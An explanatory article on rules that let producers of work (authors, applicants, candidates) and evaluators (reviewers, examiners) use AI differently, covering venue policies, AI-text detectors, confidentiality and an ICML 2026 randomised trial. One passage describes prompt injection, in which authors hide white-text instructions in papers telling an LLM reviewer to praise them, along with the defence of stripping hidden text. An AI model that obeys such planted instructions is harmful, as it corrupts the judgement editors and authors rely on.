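# Asymmetric rules for AI use by producers and evaluators of work

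## The four possible rules on who may use AI

An asymmetric rule on AI use lets one side of an evaluation use AI for things the other side may not use it for. One side is the producer, the person or organisation whose work is judged, such as a scientific author, a grant applicant, a student, a job candidate, a programmer or a company preparing its accounts. The other is the evaluator, the person or body that judges the work, such as an examiner, a recruiter, an auditor, a code reviewer or a peer reviewer (a fellow researcher who assesses a paper or proposal before it is published or funded). Often the same people play both parts. For example, ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires every paper's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025).

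The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a system trained on text that can read, write and criticise documents and code. Defenders of asymmetric rules argue that producing and judging are different jobs, and that an institution that asks for an expert's judgement is entitled to the expert's own. Critics argue that a tool that speeds up only one side overwhelms the other with work, and that evaluators will use it whatever the rule. The ICML organisers heard both views while drafting their rules for 2026. Agarwal and colleagues report that some senior researchers thought total bans unrealistic, while others stressed the damage reviewers do when they hand the reviewing to a model.

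Producers and evaluators can each be allowed or forbidden to use AI, so four rules are possible. Most scholarly publishers have a producer-only rule, under which producers may use AI but evaluators may not. In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the non-profit science journal publisher PLOS, calls this the current standard in the field.

The reverse is an evaluator-only rule. One example is the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many universities accept as proof of English. Candidates work without help, and AI marks what they say and write. According to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), the marking models were trained on thousands of answers scored by human examiners, and their marks agree with those of human markers about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree.

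The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research, restricts AI use by both producers and evaluators under the policy in *Apply Responsibly* (2025). ICLR, another large machine learning conference, allows both to use AI if they disclose it. Its 2026 reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM, "whether cosmetic or not", according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Authors must disclose their use too, according to the blogger r02b in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

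| Who may use AI | A real example |
|---|---|
| Both sides | ICLR 2026: authors and reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose it and answer for the result |
| Neither side | NIH: no applications substantially developed by AI, and no AI in reviewers' critiques |
| Producers only | PLOS: authors may use AI if they report it; reviewers may not put a submission into an AI tool |
| Evaluators only | Duolingo: AI scores every answer, and candidates must do without it |

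Few real rules fit exactly into one of the four categories. NIH lets applicants use AI in limited ways to cut paperwork. PLOS lets reviewers use it for translation or language editing if they tell the authors. Specialists disagree about how to classify ICLR's rule. Kim and colleagues class it as open use with disclosure, whereas *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the rules that let reviewers use an LLM only to polish their wording. An institution may also use AI itself in ways that it forbids to its evaluators. Hoch concedes that this can look hypocritical when publishers do it, but replies that a publisher can run AI on systems that keep manuscripts confidential. The categories therefore mostly show which side is more restricted.

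### What language models and detectors do

A producer can use an LLM to turn notes into a draft, polish an existing draft, or check for mistakes before submitting the work. An evaluator can use one to summarise the work, explain a hard passage, criticise the argument, write the report, and give it a score. An author who asks an LLM for the weak points of a draft is using it in a way that many conferences forbid for reviewers of the finished paper.

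LLMs also hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent but false statements, such as references to articles that don't exist. This can spoil the work of both producers and evaluators. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* reports that NIH has warned applicants that AI use may result in "fabricated citations". r02b describes an ICLR review, apparently written by an LLM, that wrongly insisted a paper was missing key information. The authors withdrew the paper. ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews and may discipline them for hallucinated content.

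Many institutions that restrict AI use check for it with an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine prose tends to be more predictable than human prose. Commercial products such as Pangram and GPTZero are neural networks trained on large collections of human texts paired with AI imitations. A detector can miss AI text or flag human text as AI. The second mistake, called a false positive, is usually worse because an innocent person then faces a misconduct accusation that is hard to disprove.

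AI detectors got a bad reputation early. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell cautions that this result may not hold for current systems, and it doesn't hold for the best ones. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English documents by human writers, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. (One author works for Pangram.) But detectors still vary enormously. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), their false-positive rates on a single set of academic texts from before ChatGPT ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%.

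The hard case now is text that a person wrote and an LLM then polished. Saha and colleagues had LLMs improve the grammar and flow of peer reviews from 2017 and earlier. Pangram and GPTZero then labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews "AI". NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, collected over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their reviews with an LLM, as many conferences allow, a 3% error rate would have produced 2,250 false accusations, and even a 0.1% rate would have produced 75. Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such texts, but treating that label as proof of AI use can also lead to false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed and lower-confidence labels.

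Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows polishing and forbids the rest. Newer tests by Desai and colleagues, which had models identify who had the ideas in a text as well as who wrote the prose, give some reason to think this is changing. When the ideas were human and the prose was AI's, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a human 99.3% of the time. The sample was 860 documents of many kinds, and an error rate of 0.7% would mean about 500 false accusations across 75,000 polished reviews. The result is still a large improvement, and it might be good enough for a conference that used it only to open an inquiry.

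### Judging a product and judging a person

Whether a producer's use of AI does any harm depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A reviewer who checks whether a paper is sound is judging the paper itself. AI help is harmless in principle here, because who or what wrote the sentences doesn't affect whether the proof holds or the data support the conclusion. An examiner who sets an essay wants to know whether the student can write one. The essay matters only as evidence of that skill, and if an LLM wrote it, the mark measures the LLM's writing instead of the student's.

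Duolingo's rule makes sense in these terms. Duolingo defines true proficiency as the ability to use a language "in any setting, without any support", and its *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026) bars even handwritten notes. AI marking doesn't defeat the exam's purpose, because the exam tests the test taker's English and the marker only has to score it correctly.

Employers often allow AI in one part of an application and forbid it in another. The US financial company Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* permit AI for formatting and proofreading a résumé and for practising interviews, but forbid it in assessments and interviews unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted a similar split in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Candidates may polish their written materials with Claude but may not normally use AI in a live interview. Both companies' bans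 begin roughly where the employer starts to measure what the candidate can do alone. Neither rule settles whether the employer may use AI. Futurism's *None for Thee* reports that Goldman Sachs barred student applicants from using ChatGPT in interviews while sorting candidates through HireVue, an AI-powered video platform, so Goldman is another case in which only the evaluator may use AI.

Plenty of work falls between the two. Reviewers can assess a grant proposal as a plan, but the money goes to particular people who must carry out that plan. NIH refuses applications substantially developed by AI because it does not consider them the applicants' original ideas. A journal article is closer to a pure product, but it also earns its authors credit. PLOS lets authors use LLMs to write but requires the hypotheses, interpretations and conclusions to be the authors' own.

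"In principle" also allows for problems in practice. A hallucinated reference damages the product itself. AI can also help producers turn out more work than evaluators have time to read, a harm that inspecting any single paper would not reveal.

Judging a person also requires more of a detector than judging a text. Schnell separates classifying a text as human-like or machine-like from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Even the best AI detector would pass an essay written by the student's sister. Only controlled conditions, such as a supervised exam room, come close to certifying who did the work.

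### How far an evaluator may go

Evaluators can use an LLM to varying degrees. In the most limited use, a reviewer writes the report and has the LLM tidy the language. A reviewer may also ask it to explain a concept or find related papers, to understand the work better. A more extensive use is to have it look for faults, such as a gap in a proof or a missing experiment. In the most extensive use, the LLM decides whether to accept the work or what grade or score to give it.

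Most rules set their limit somewhere along this scale. Kim and colleagues surveyed computing conferences and a few general science journals and found that the limits vary widely. The computer vision conference CVPR banned LLMs from reviewing in 2026. *Nature* and the human-computer interaction conference CHI permit help with language only. NeurIPS in 2025 also let reviewers use an LLM to understand concepts. ICML in 2026 had two policies, one that banned LLMs and another that allowed polishing and understanding but no fault-finding. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language processing, permits tools that help check proofs, which is already a kind of fault-finding. Venues generally do not let an LLM decide the verdict. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) found that finance and accounting journals that let referees use LLMs allow only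 clerical uses and keep the assessment for the human.

Total bans are more common in medicine than in computing. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) checked 111 venues in May 2026 and found bans at 28 of 48 leading medical journals and 13 of 63 AI conferences. Another 17 of the conferences had no policy.

The steps are hard to separate. In one of the simulations by Saha and colleagues, the reviewer supplies the key points, about 163 words, and an LLM with access to the paper expands them into a review of about 679. The main judgements are the reviewer's, but the LLM supplies three quarters of the length and cannot elaborate that much without adding something of its own. Saha and colleagues also found that a reviewer who uploads the paper while asking for a polish, or who forgets to tell the LLM to leave the content alone, may get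 back points that were never in the draft. Summarising is also hard to classify, because whoever summarises a paper decides what matters in it, even if the summary seems to be only an aid to understanding. Agarwal and colleagues explain that ICML forbade it even under the permissive policy to keep the assessment human.

Many venues, wherever they fall on the scale, also forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript to an AI tool. Of the 18 medical journals that Fichtl and colleagues found to allow some AI use, 15 have this ban. An LLM can't explain or check a paper it hasn't been given, so an upload ban in effect limits reviewers to using AI for polishing and general background questions, whatever else the journal's policy permits.

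There is some evidence that finding faults and giving a verdict are different abilities in models as well. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which of them the top three finance journals published within two years. The model's scores for correctness and clarity helped to predict publication. Its scores for originality and significance did not, and GPT-5 did no better on those two. The result rests on few cases, since only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals.

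Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. It raised a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers, but was more generous, giving an average score of 6.8 compared with their 4.3. Its scores ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the human scores (a correlation of 0.62), so a conference could correct for some of the generosity. Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier. Far stronger models have come out since, and the gap between how well they find faults and how well they weigh them may have narrowed.

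## Journals and conferences that allow AI to authors but not to reviewers

Publishers and conferences agree far more about AI use by authors than by reviewers. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) compared 15 policy documents from ten organisations, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and NeurIPS. All ten hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper. Nine have rules on disclosing AI use, and the tenth, the AI ethics conference AIES, forbids LLM-written text. Their rules for reviewers range from a ban on AI to open use with disclosure.

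The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations most medical journals follow, lets each journal decide whether reviewers may use AI. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose what they used. Their duty of confidentiality may also prevent them from uploading the manuscript to an AI tool.

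Many publishers specify how reviewers may use AI. *Science* forbids reviewers to use generative AI, according to Hoch, while PLOS lets them use it to translate or edit their own comments. Elsevier's *Using AI in peer review with confidence* lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written, but tells them to keep manuscripts out of AI tools. According to Li, Springer Nature permits some AI assistance, discourages the use of AI for deeper analysis and bars uploads to outside AI services.

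AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, had one of the strictest rules allowing AI to authors but not to reviewers for its 2026 meeting. It let authors use LLMs and held them responsible for the result. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) barred reviewers from writing reviews with generative AI or entering "any content from any submission or review" into it. Reviewers who broke the rule could have their own papers rejected.

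For its 2026 conference, FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, barred authors from generating text with LLMs and reviewers from writing reviews with them, though both could get help with grammar. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that authors may now generate content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it, but for reviewers they announced "clearer boundaries".

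The newest counts, from Fichtl and colleagues, cover highly ranked AI conferences and the highest-impact journals in six branches of medicine.

| Rule for reviewers | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue runs AI-assisted reviewing itself | 1 | 1 |

Fichtl and colleagues attribute the difference to medicine's more developed publication ethics, especially the ICMJE recommendations. That explains why nearly every medical journal has a policy, but not why most chose a ban, since the ICMJE lets journals permit AI use. Sensitive patient data may be part of the reason.

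Counts of bans also depend on whether researchers include policies that let reviewers use AI to polish their wording. Li lists FAccT among the organisations that prohibit AI in reviewing, although its 2026 rule allowed language checks. Li also puts the publisher Taylor & Francis in this group, whereas Saha and colleagues list it as allowing polishing.

### Confidentiality

Authors give reviewers unpublished work in confidence. The computer architecture conference ISCA also expects reviewers to destroy their copies afterwards, which is hard to ensure once a copy is on an AI company's servers. Its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* warn that even a draft review can reveal what a paper contains and that reviewers could be liable for the breach of confidentiality. The guidelines therefore prohibit reviewers from using AI for reviewing in any way. Hoch adds that a manuscript could enter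 a model's training data and affect what other users see.

One objection to the confidentiality argument is that a model running on the reviewer's own computer doesn't send the manuscript anywhere. The argument is also much weaker for a preprint, a paper that its authors have already made public before review. For its 2027 conference, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will post every submission publicly with the authors' consent, partly so that reviewers can use LLMs without breaching confidentiality. It lets both authors and reviewers use LLMs and expects them to disclose how.

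This solution has drawbacks. STOC gave up anonymous authorship in the same reform, partly because anonymity would make its other new policies hard to run. Fields that depend on hiding authors' names would lose more. Many papers, especially those with commercial or patient data, cannot go public before review. A private tool avoids that problem, but a journal can't see which tool a reviewer used or how it was set up. A ban on all uploads is also much easier to explain than a list of approved products. Some authors don't want any model, however secure, to read their papers, and ICML's *LLM Policy* lists respecting their wishes as one of its aims.

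Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to forbid uploads to outside services, but not to forbid all AI. Institutions that restrict reviewers usually have other reasons too. PREreview, a platform where volunteers review preprints, has no confidential manuscripts to protect, but it still expects people to write the reviews (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*).

### Responsibility for the verdict

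One reason for treating reviewers differently is that they owe authors a judgement that they formed by reading the paper and can defend. FAccT (2026) describes peer review as a dialogue and calls an LLM-written review a breach of the "implicit contract" between reviewers and authors. Editors also choose reviewers for their expertise. A reviewer who signs a model's report misrepresents where the judgement came from, which Hoch lists as a form of fraud.

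For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 organisers of AI and human-computer interaction conferences and analysed 448 social media posts. They found broad agreement that AI may help with clarity or structure but that humans should judge novelty, contribution and acceptance. One organiser worried most about area chairs, the senior reviewers who summarise the other reviews and recommend a decision, because an AI-drafted summary can undermine the decision. The sample is small and the posts came from keyword searches, so the study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold them.

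Critics ask why reviewers can't take responsibility for AI-assisted work when authors already do. In *Permitting disclosed AI assistance in peer review*, Carobene argues for comparable rules for authors and reviewers, with secure tools and disclosure. QIP, a quantum information conference, has adopted a similar approach. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* allows AI assistance if reviewers evaluate the paper themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on and disclose their use of AI.

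In practice, though, responsibility works differently for authors and reviewers. An author's name stays on the paper, so a hallucinated reference can embarrass the author years later. Most reviewers are anonymous to everyone but the organisers, so a careless review rarely harms their reputation. A rule that makes reviewers "fully responsible" therefore needs some way of checking their reviews.

Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. ICLR treats a large mismatch between the assessment and the final review as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers. A reviewer could have an LLM write the original assessment too, which ICLR forbids but can't always detect. Still, the requirement directly tests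 whether the reviewer had a view before the model supplied one. A ban on AI doesn't test this, since a reviewer can obey it and barely read the paper.

### Independence

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because different people notice different problems. If the reviewers all consult the same model, the editor may get something closer to one opinion than several. Chakravorti and colleagues report similar worries about over-standardised reviews.

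Reviewers who all rely on one model could miss far more fatal flaws than reviewers who work independently. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three instead copy their criticisms from one model that also misses such flaws 30% of the time, the chance is 30%. Even a model that missed only 10% would leave the authors and the editor worse off than three independent humans would.

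But the result reverses if reviewers use the model in addition to reading the paper themselves. With three independent humans and one model whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, all four miss the flaw only 0.8% of the time. These numbers are invented, and human errors are never fully independent, because reviewers in one field share training and fashions. Still, the calculation shows that independence is an argument against reviewers replacing their own reading with a model's, but can be an argument for using a model as well.

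There is some evidence that models add something to peer review. Fichtl and colleagues broke reviews down into separate concerns and pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. On ICLR papers, GPT-5 raised 52% of them, while a single human raised 27% of those found by the other reviewers. But GPT-5's reviews were about seven times as long, and when the researchers compared equal numbers of concerns, it did roughly as well as a human reviewer.

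A rule that relies on reviewers reading a paper before they use AI has to deal with those who don't. Authors can hide instructions in a paper, for instance in white text, that tell an LLM to praise it. This "prompt injection" came up in 46 of the 448 posts that Chakravorti and colleagues studied. Because reviewers share models, one hidden sentence could sway every reviewer who pastes the file into a chatbot, whereas authors would have to persuade three human readers separately. Organisers can strip hidden text before sending papers out. They can also run a single AI review themselves, which adds a reading without affecting the human reviews.

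### The quality of AI judgement

Some restrictions rest on the simpler claim that AI reviews are bad. Hoch fears a loss of rigour and specificity. In tests by Fichtl and colleagues, Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave ICLR papers an average score of about 7.9 and scored rejected papers about as highly as accepted ones. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.53 points for human reviewers. It also missed more than half of the human reviewers' concerns that the study classed as essential. A journal that lets reviewers use any model gets reviews from weak models as well as strong ones.

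However, AI reviews should be compared with the reviews that journals actually receive, which are often written by tired people. One organiser told Chakravorti and colleagues that human reviews are sometimes "short and low in quality", and others described a small pool of unpaid reviewers with too many papers.

The claim that models can't do the work is also quickly becoming outdated. Hoch wrote that machines were a long way from replicating human cognition. STOC's organisers now write that AI tools make it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems, and they expect LLMs to help reviewers check correctness and previous work. It would be strange to trust a model to help prove a theorem but forbid anyone to use it to check the proof. AISTATS, which was strict with its reviewers in 2026, also seems to see some value in the technology, since its 2027 schedule includes an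 AI review that authors receive along with the human ones.

Defenders of restrictions can reply that checking a proof is different from deciding whether the theorem matters. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for originality and significance did not help to predict publication, which fits this argument, although the model is old. This is a reason to leave the verdict to humans, but it does little to support banning AI from looking for errors, and it may weaken as models improve. Responsibility and independence would still be good reasons for a human verdict even if the best model judged papers better than most reviewers.

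### What eleven improved algorithms show

Suwannik (2026) argues in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* that authors with AI will find things that reviewers without it will miss, which is a reason not to restrict reviewers' use of AI.

Suwannik first used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for recent papers with public code and data in respectable journals. The code generally had to run on at least two datasets within 30 seconds. Suwannik then gave each paper to Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes and runs software, and told it to reproduce the published result and beat it. Claude Code could choose the measure and the dataset, had up to 20 attempts, and had to stop at its first success.

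It reported an improvement on all eleven papers, each within a working day. A combinatorial optimisation method became 193 times faster, and a bioinformatics program typically ran 10.5 times faster. In computational physics, it found that the original code solved a harder problem than necessary. Suwannik says that in more than one case the overlooked property was easy to derive in hindsight and that peer review should have caught it. Authors can now use AI to find such properties before they submit, but confidentiality rules stop reviewers from doing the same.

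Suwannik still calls those rules "prudent" and wants to keep them, but proposes that authors post preprints, which anyone may then analyse with AI, and that journals let reviewers opt in to using AI to find methodological problems if they disclose it. STOC's public submissions are close to the first idea.

The success rate of 11 out of 11 can't be extended to papers in general, because Suwannik hand-picked papers with public code and fast experiments. Such papers are ideal for a coding agent, and most research isn't like that. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 11 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

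The improvements are also provisional. Suwannik didn't audit the code, run it outside Claude Code, or check whether anyone had already published the same ideas. Some methods improved on one measure and got worse on another. The network security experiment replaced the paper's proprietary simulator with a home-made one and used 50 test networks instead of 200. In other cases the agent misidentified data files or used a synthetic dataset, and a human had to catch the problem.

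More importantly, the study had no reviewers. Testing the argument would require giving the same papers to reviewers with and without AI and comparing what they caught. A paper can also be sound even if someone could make its algorithm faster. Reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are well supported and important, and few would spend a working day trying to improve on its method.

Two less impressive findings support Suwannik's case better. In the pattern mining experiment, an older, standard method clearly beat the paper's new one on the chosen dataset. The published code also gave different pattern counts from those in the paper, which suggests that it may not have been the version the authors tested. A reviewer should know about such problems, but an author has little incentive to look for them. If authors use AI mainly to strengthen their results, reviewers will need it most to find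 the weaknesses that authors would rather not find. The eleven chosen cases show that an agent can uncover such problems in papers that have already passed review, but not how common the problems are.

### How many reviewers use AI anyway

In December 2025 *Nature* reported a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI, a figure that Fichtl and colleagues also cite. The figure includes permitted uses such as polishing, so it doesn't show that half of reviewers break the rules. Frontiers also gives its reviewers an AI assistant, so it has an interest in showing that demand exists.

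Estimates based on the text of reviews are lower. Saha and colleagues cite an analysis of four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, which found that LLMs had done more than light editing on between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text. Pangram's makers later announced that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated.

Saha and colleagues think that the 21% may be too high. In their own test, Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, though it may have seen those old human reviews in training. It did worse on mixed text, but its 3.1% error rate on reviews that an LLM had only polished can't explain much of the 21%. Even if every ICLR reviewer who didn't generate a review had polished one with an LLM, the same error rates would imply that about 19% of reviews were fully generated. The greater uncertainty is about reviewers who wrote down their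 main points and had an LLM expand them. Pangram's count probably includes some of these reviews, but nobody knows how many.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI in 2026 if they disclosed it, so the figure doesn't measure violations of a ban. Whether a flagged review broke the rules depends on what the reviewer declared and how strictly one reads the policy.

Vicario, who directs research integrity at Frontiers, argues on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that blanket bans only lead reviewers to hide their AI use. Publishers screen manuscripts with AI and authors write with it, so a ban makes reviewers the exception. Some reviewers would plausibly admit to using AI if they could do so safely. But Sansing reports that PREreview, which asks reviewers to declare AI use and doesn't want to punish them for it, still finds undeclared reviews that seem AI-written. It also has a problem with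 people who declare their AI use properly but publish many reviews very quickly.

### Authors who disclose and reviewers who decline

Authors also have reasons not to disclose AI use. Journals tell them in detail what to disclose and where, but Li found that none of the ten organisations tells reviewers how to interpret the disclosure. Only Wiley states that AI use is not grounds for rejection, and it does so in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never read. None of the ten has a complaints procedure for authors who think that a disclosure led to an unfair review. ICLR tells reviewers what to do if they suspect that an author has hidden AI use, but not what to do if the author has disclosed it.

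Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered a manuscript's average rating and made ratings vary more, especially when AI had generated content. Authors who disclose AI help may therefore get lower ratings than those who say nothing. In a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers that Li also cites, 17% of mid-career respondents had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and 47% were willing to. The survey doesn't establish that fear of reviewers was the cause. Vicario's own post is a small example of the problem. It ended with a note that Claude had polished the text, and one reader asked whether an LLM had written it.

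Li proposes that reviewer guidelines forbid any penalty for AI use unless the reviewer can name a specific problem with the work. This suits journals that want to judge only the product, but is less suitable where authors also earn credit for their ideas. According to the FAccT (2026) author guide, the required AI statement is meant to help reviewers evaluate the authors' contributions, so reviewers are presumably supposed to consider it. Wiley offers a simpler protection by putting the disclosure in the cover letter, where only editors see it. Li objects that this makes the process less transparent to readers, but a journal could publish the statement after acceptance.

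Hullman and Siddiq (2026) maintain a public statement, *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, whose supporters decline to review papers that appear to consist mostly of AI-generated prose. They argue that peer review assumes authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them, and that heavily AI-written prose weakens that assumption. Volunteers, they argue, may spend their limited time on papers where they have less doubt.

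The commitment is narrower than a ban because it doesn't include recommending rejection. It also includes the caveat that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how much the authors were involved. Its only standard of evidence is "reasonable grounds", and reviewers who send a manuscript to an outside detector would still be breaching confidentiality. Many will therefore have to rely on their own judgment of whether the prose sounds like AI or on the author's disclosure, so authors who honestly disclose AI use are the easiest to turn away.

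So an author may follow all the journal's rules and still have trouble finding reviewers. If many careful reviewers decline, the papers will go to reviewers who mind AI less, some of whom may be more willing to use it for the review. Hullman and Siddiq don't regard the commitment as a long-term solution. They want journals and conferences to find better ways to ensure that authors stand behind their papers before sending them out for review.

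## A randomised trial of a reviewer ban at ICML 2026

Most journals and conferences chose their rules for reviewers without evidence of what such rules do. In 2026, ICML ran two reviewer policies at once, one that banned LLMs and one that was more permissive. It assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy at random and compared the results. Kim and colleagues, who included the conference's four program chairs, describe the trial and the survey that followed it.

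The conference received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. According to ICML's *Reviewer Instructions*, authors could use generative AI for research and writing but were responsible for the result, and submitting low-quality AI output could count as misconduct. The trial varied only the rule for reviewers.

The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, as ICML had done for all reviewers the year before. It excused only inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written. They could not ask it for strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors. They could upload the paper only to a service that didn't train on it and limited how long it kept the data. In ICML's example workflow, reviewers read with the LLM's help, formed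 and wrote down their judgement without it, and then used it to polish the final text. Both policies restricted reviewers more than authors.

### How authors and reviewers chose

In November 2025 the organisers invited 500 past reviewers to answer questions about the policies, but only 74 did. According to Agarwal and colleagues, about 40% of them strongly preferred a ban, about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy, and about half said that as authors they would insist on a ban. Actual authors insisted on one less often. They required a ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) and accepted either policy for the rest. Requiring a ban had a drawback for authors, since any who also reviewed had to be willing to review under it.

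The organisers also asked 16,824 reviewers for their preference. About half of them (8,387) would accept either policy, while 5,711 (33.9%) wanted the permissive one and 2,726 (16.2%) wanted the ban. The organisers then gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and 63% were under the ban. Apart from 486 late recruits, who got the ban automatically, everyone under it had either chosen it or agreed to accept it. This makes ICML an easier test of compliance than a journal that imposes a ban on everybody.

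The rule for area chairs is less clear. ICML's *Area Chair Instructions* forbade them to use generative AI in any form, but Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 who answered the later survey, 75 (46.9%) had used an LLM. The program chairs described the rule in two very different ways, so it is not surprising that many area chairs missed it.

### An AI reviewer for authors only

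For twelve days in January, ICML also let authors send drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), an AI reviewer that returned comments in about half an hour. Only the authors saw the comments. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that PAT handled about 4,500 papers.

PAT divides a paper into parts and gives the harder parts more computing time. Separate AI agents check each part with the whole paper in view, and a final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch hallucinations. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for this design in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. A model checking a long paper in one go has too little room to work through every proof, and running it many times finds more errors but also produces many false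 alarms that somebody has to sort. The tool doesn't score or rank papers.

The Google team tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that had been corrected or retracted because of errors in equations or proofs. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAT found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same model found 16 (55.2%). This is impressive, but the test was small, the tool's makers ran it, and it didn't count false alarms. ICML authors used a version of PAT that ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

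Authors who responded to a survey about PAT were enthusiastic. Of the 869 responses, 35.4% of those from authors whose papers contained theory said that PAT had found a significant gap that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those from authors whose papers contained experiments said that they had run new ones because of the feedback. One user described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". However, satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, and only 64.8% called the feedback mostly or entirely factual. The published figures for how many found it very or mostly helpful also differ. The retrospective gives 73.3%, and the later paper, which counts 733 responses, gives 90.7%.

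PAT made the asymmetry at ICML unusually sharp. The conference arranged for authors to have AI look for weaknesses in their papers, but it barred reviewers under both policies from asking an LLM to do the same.

### The paper comparison and the reviewer comparison

The trial contained two separate randomisations. For the paper comparison, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, switched a random 1,686 to the conservative policy, and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Switched papers got only reviewers who were under the ban, but permissive papers could get reviewers under either policy, which weakens the contrast. The two groups also had somewhat different reviewers, because a reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy could never receive a switched paper.

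The reviewer comparison avoids this problem. It used reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed both. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. For 940 papers, each group wrote at least one review, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper.

Area chairs rated the quality of reviews without seeing which policy each reviewer had. Kim and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each area chair was, which put the ratings on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The table gives the permissive result minus the conservative result, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

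| Outcome | Paper comparison | Reviewer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) | not applicable |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

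Kim and colleagues publish averages and significance tests but no intervals for the first three outcomes in the paper comparison, so the intervals here are calculated from their published figures.

The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the permissive ones, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. The score results are precise enough to rule out any sizeable average effect of the policy. The acceptance result is less precise and would also fit a difference of two percentage points, or about 480 papers across the main track. ICML had promised to compensate if reviewers under one policy scored systematically higher, and these results gave it no reason to.

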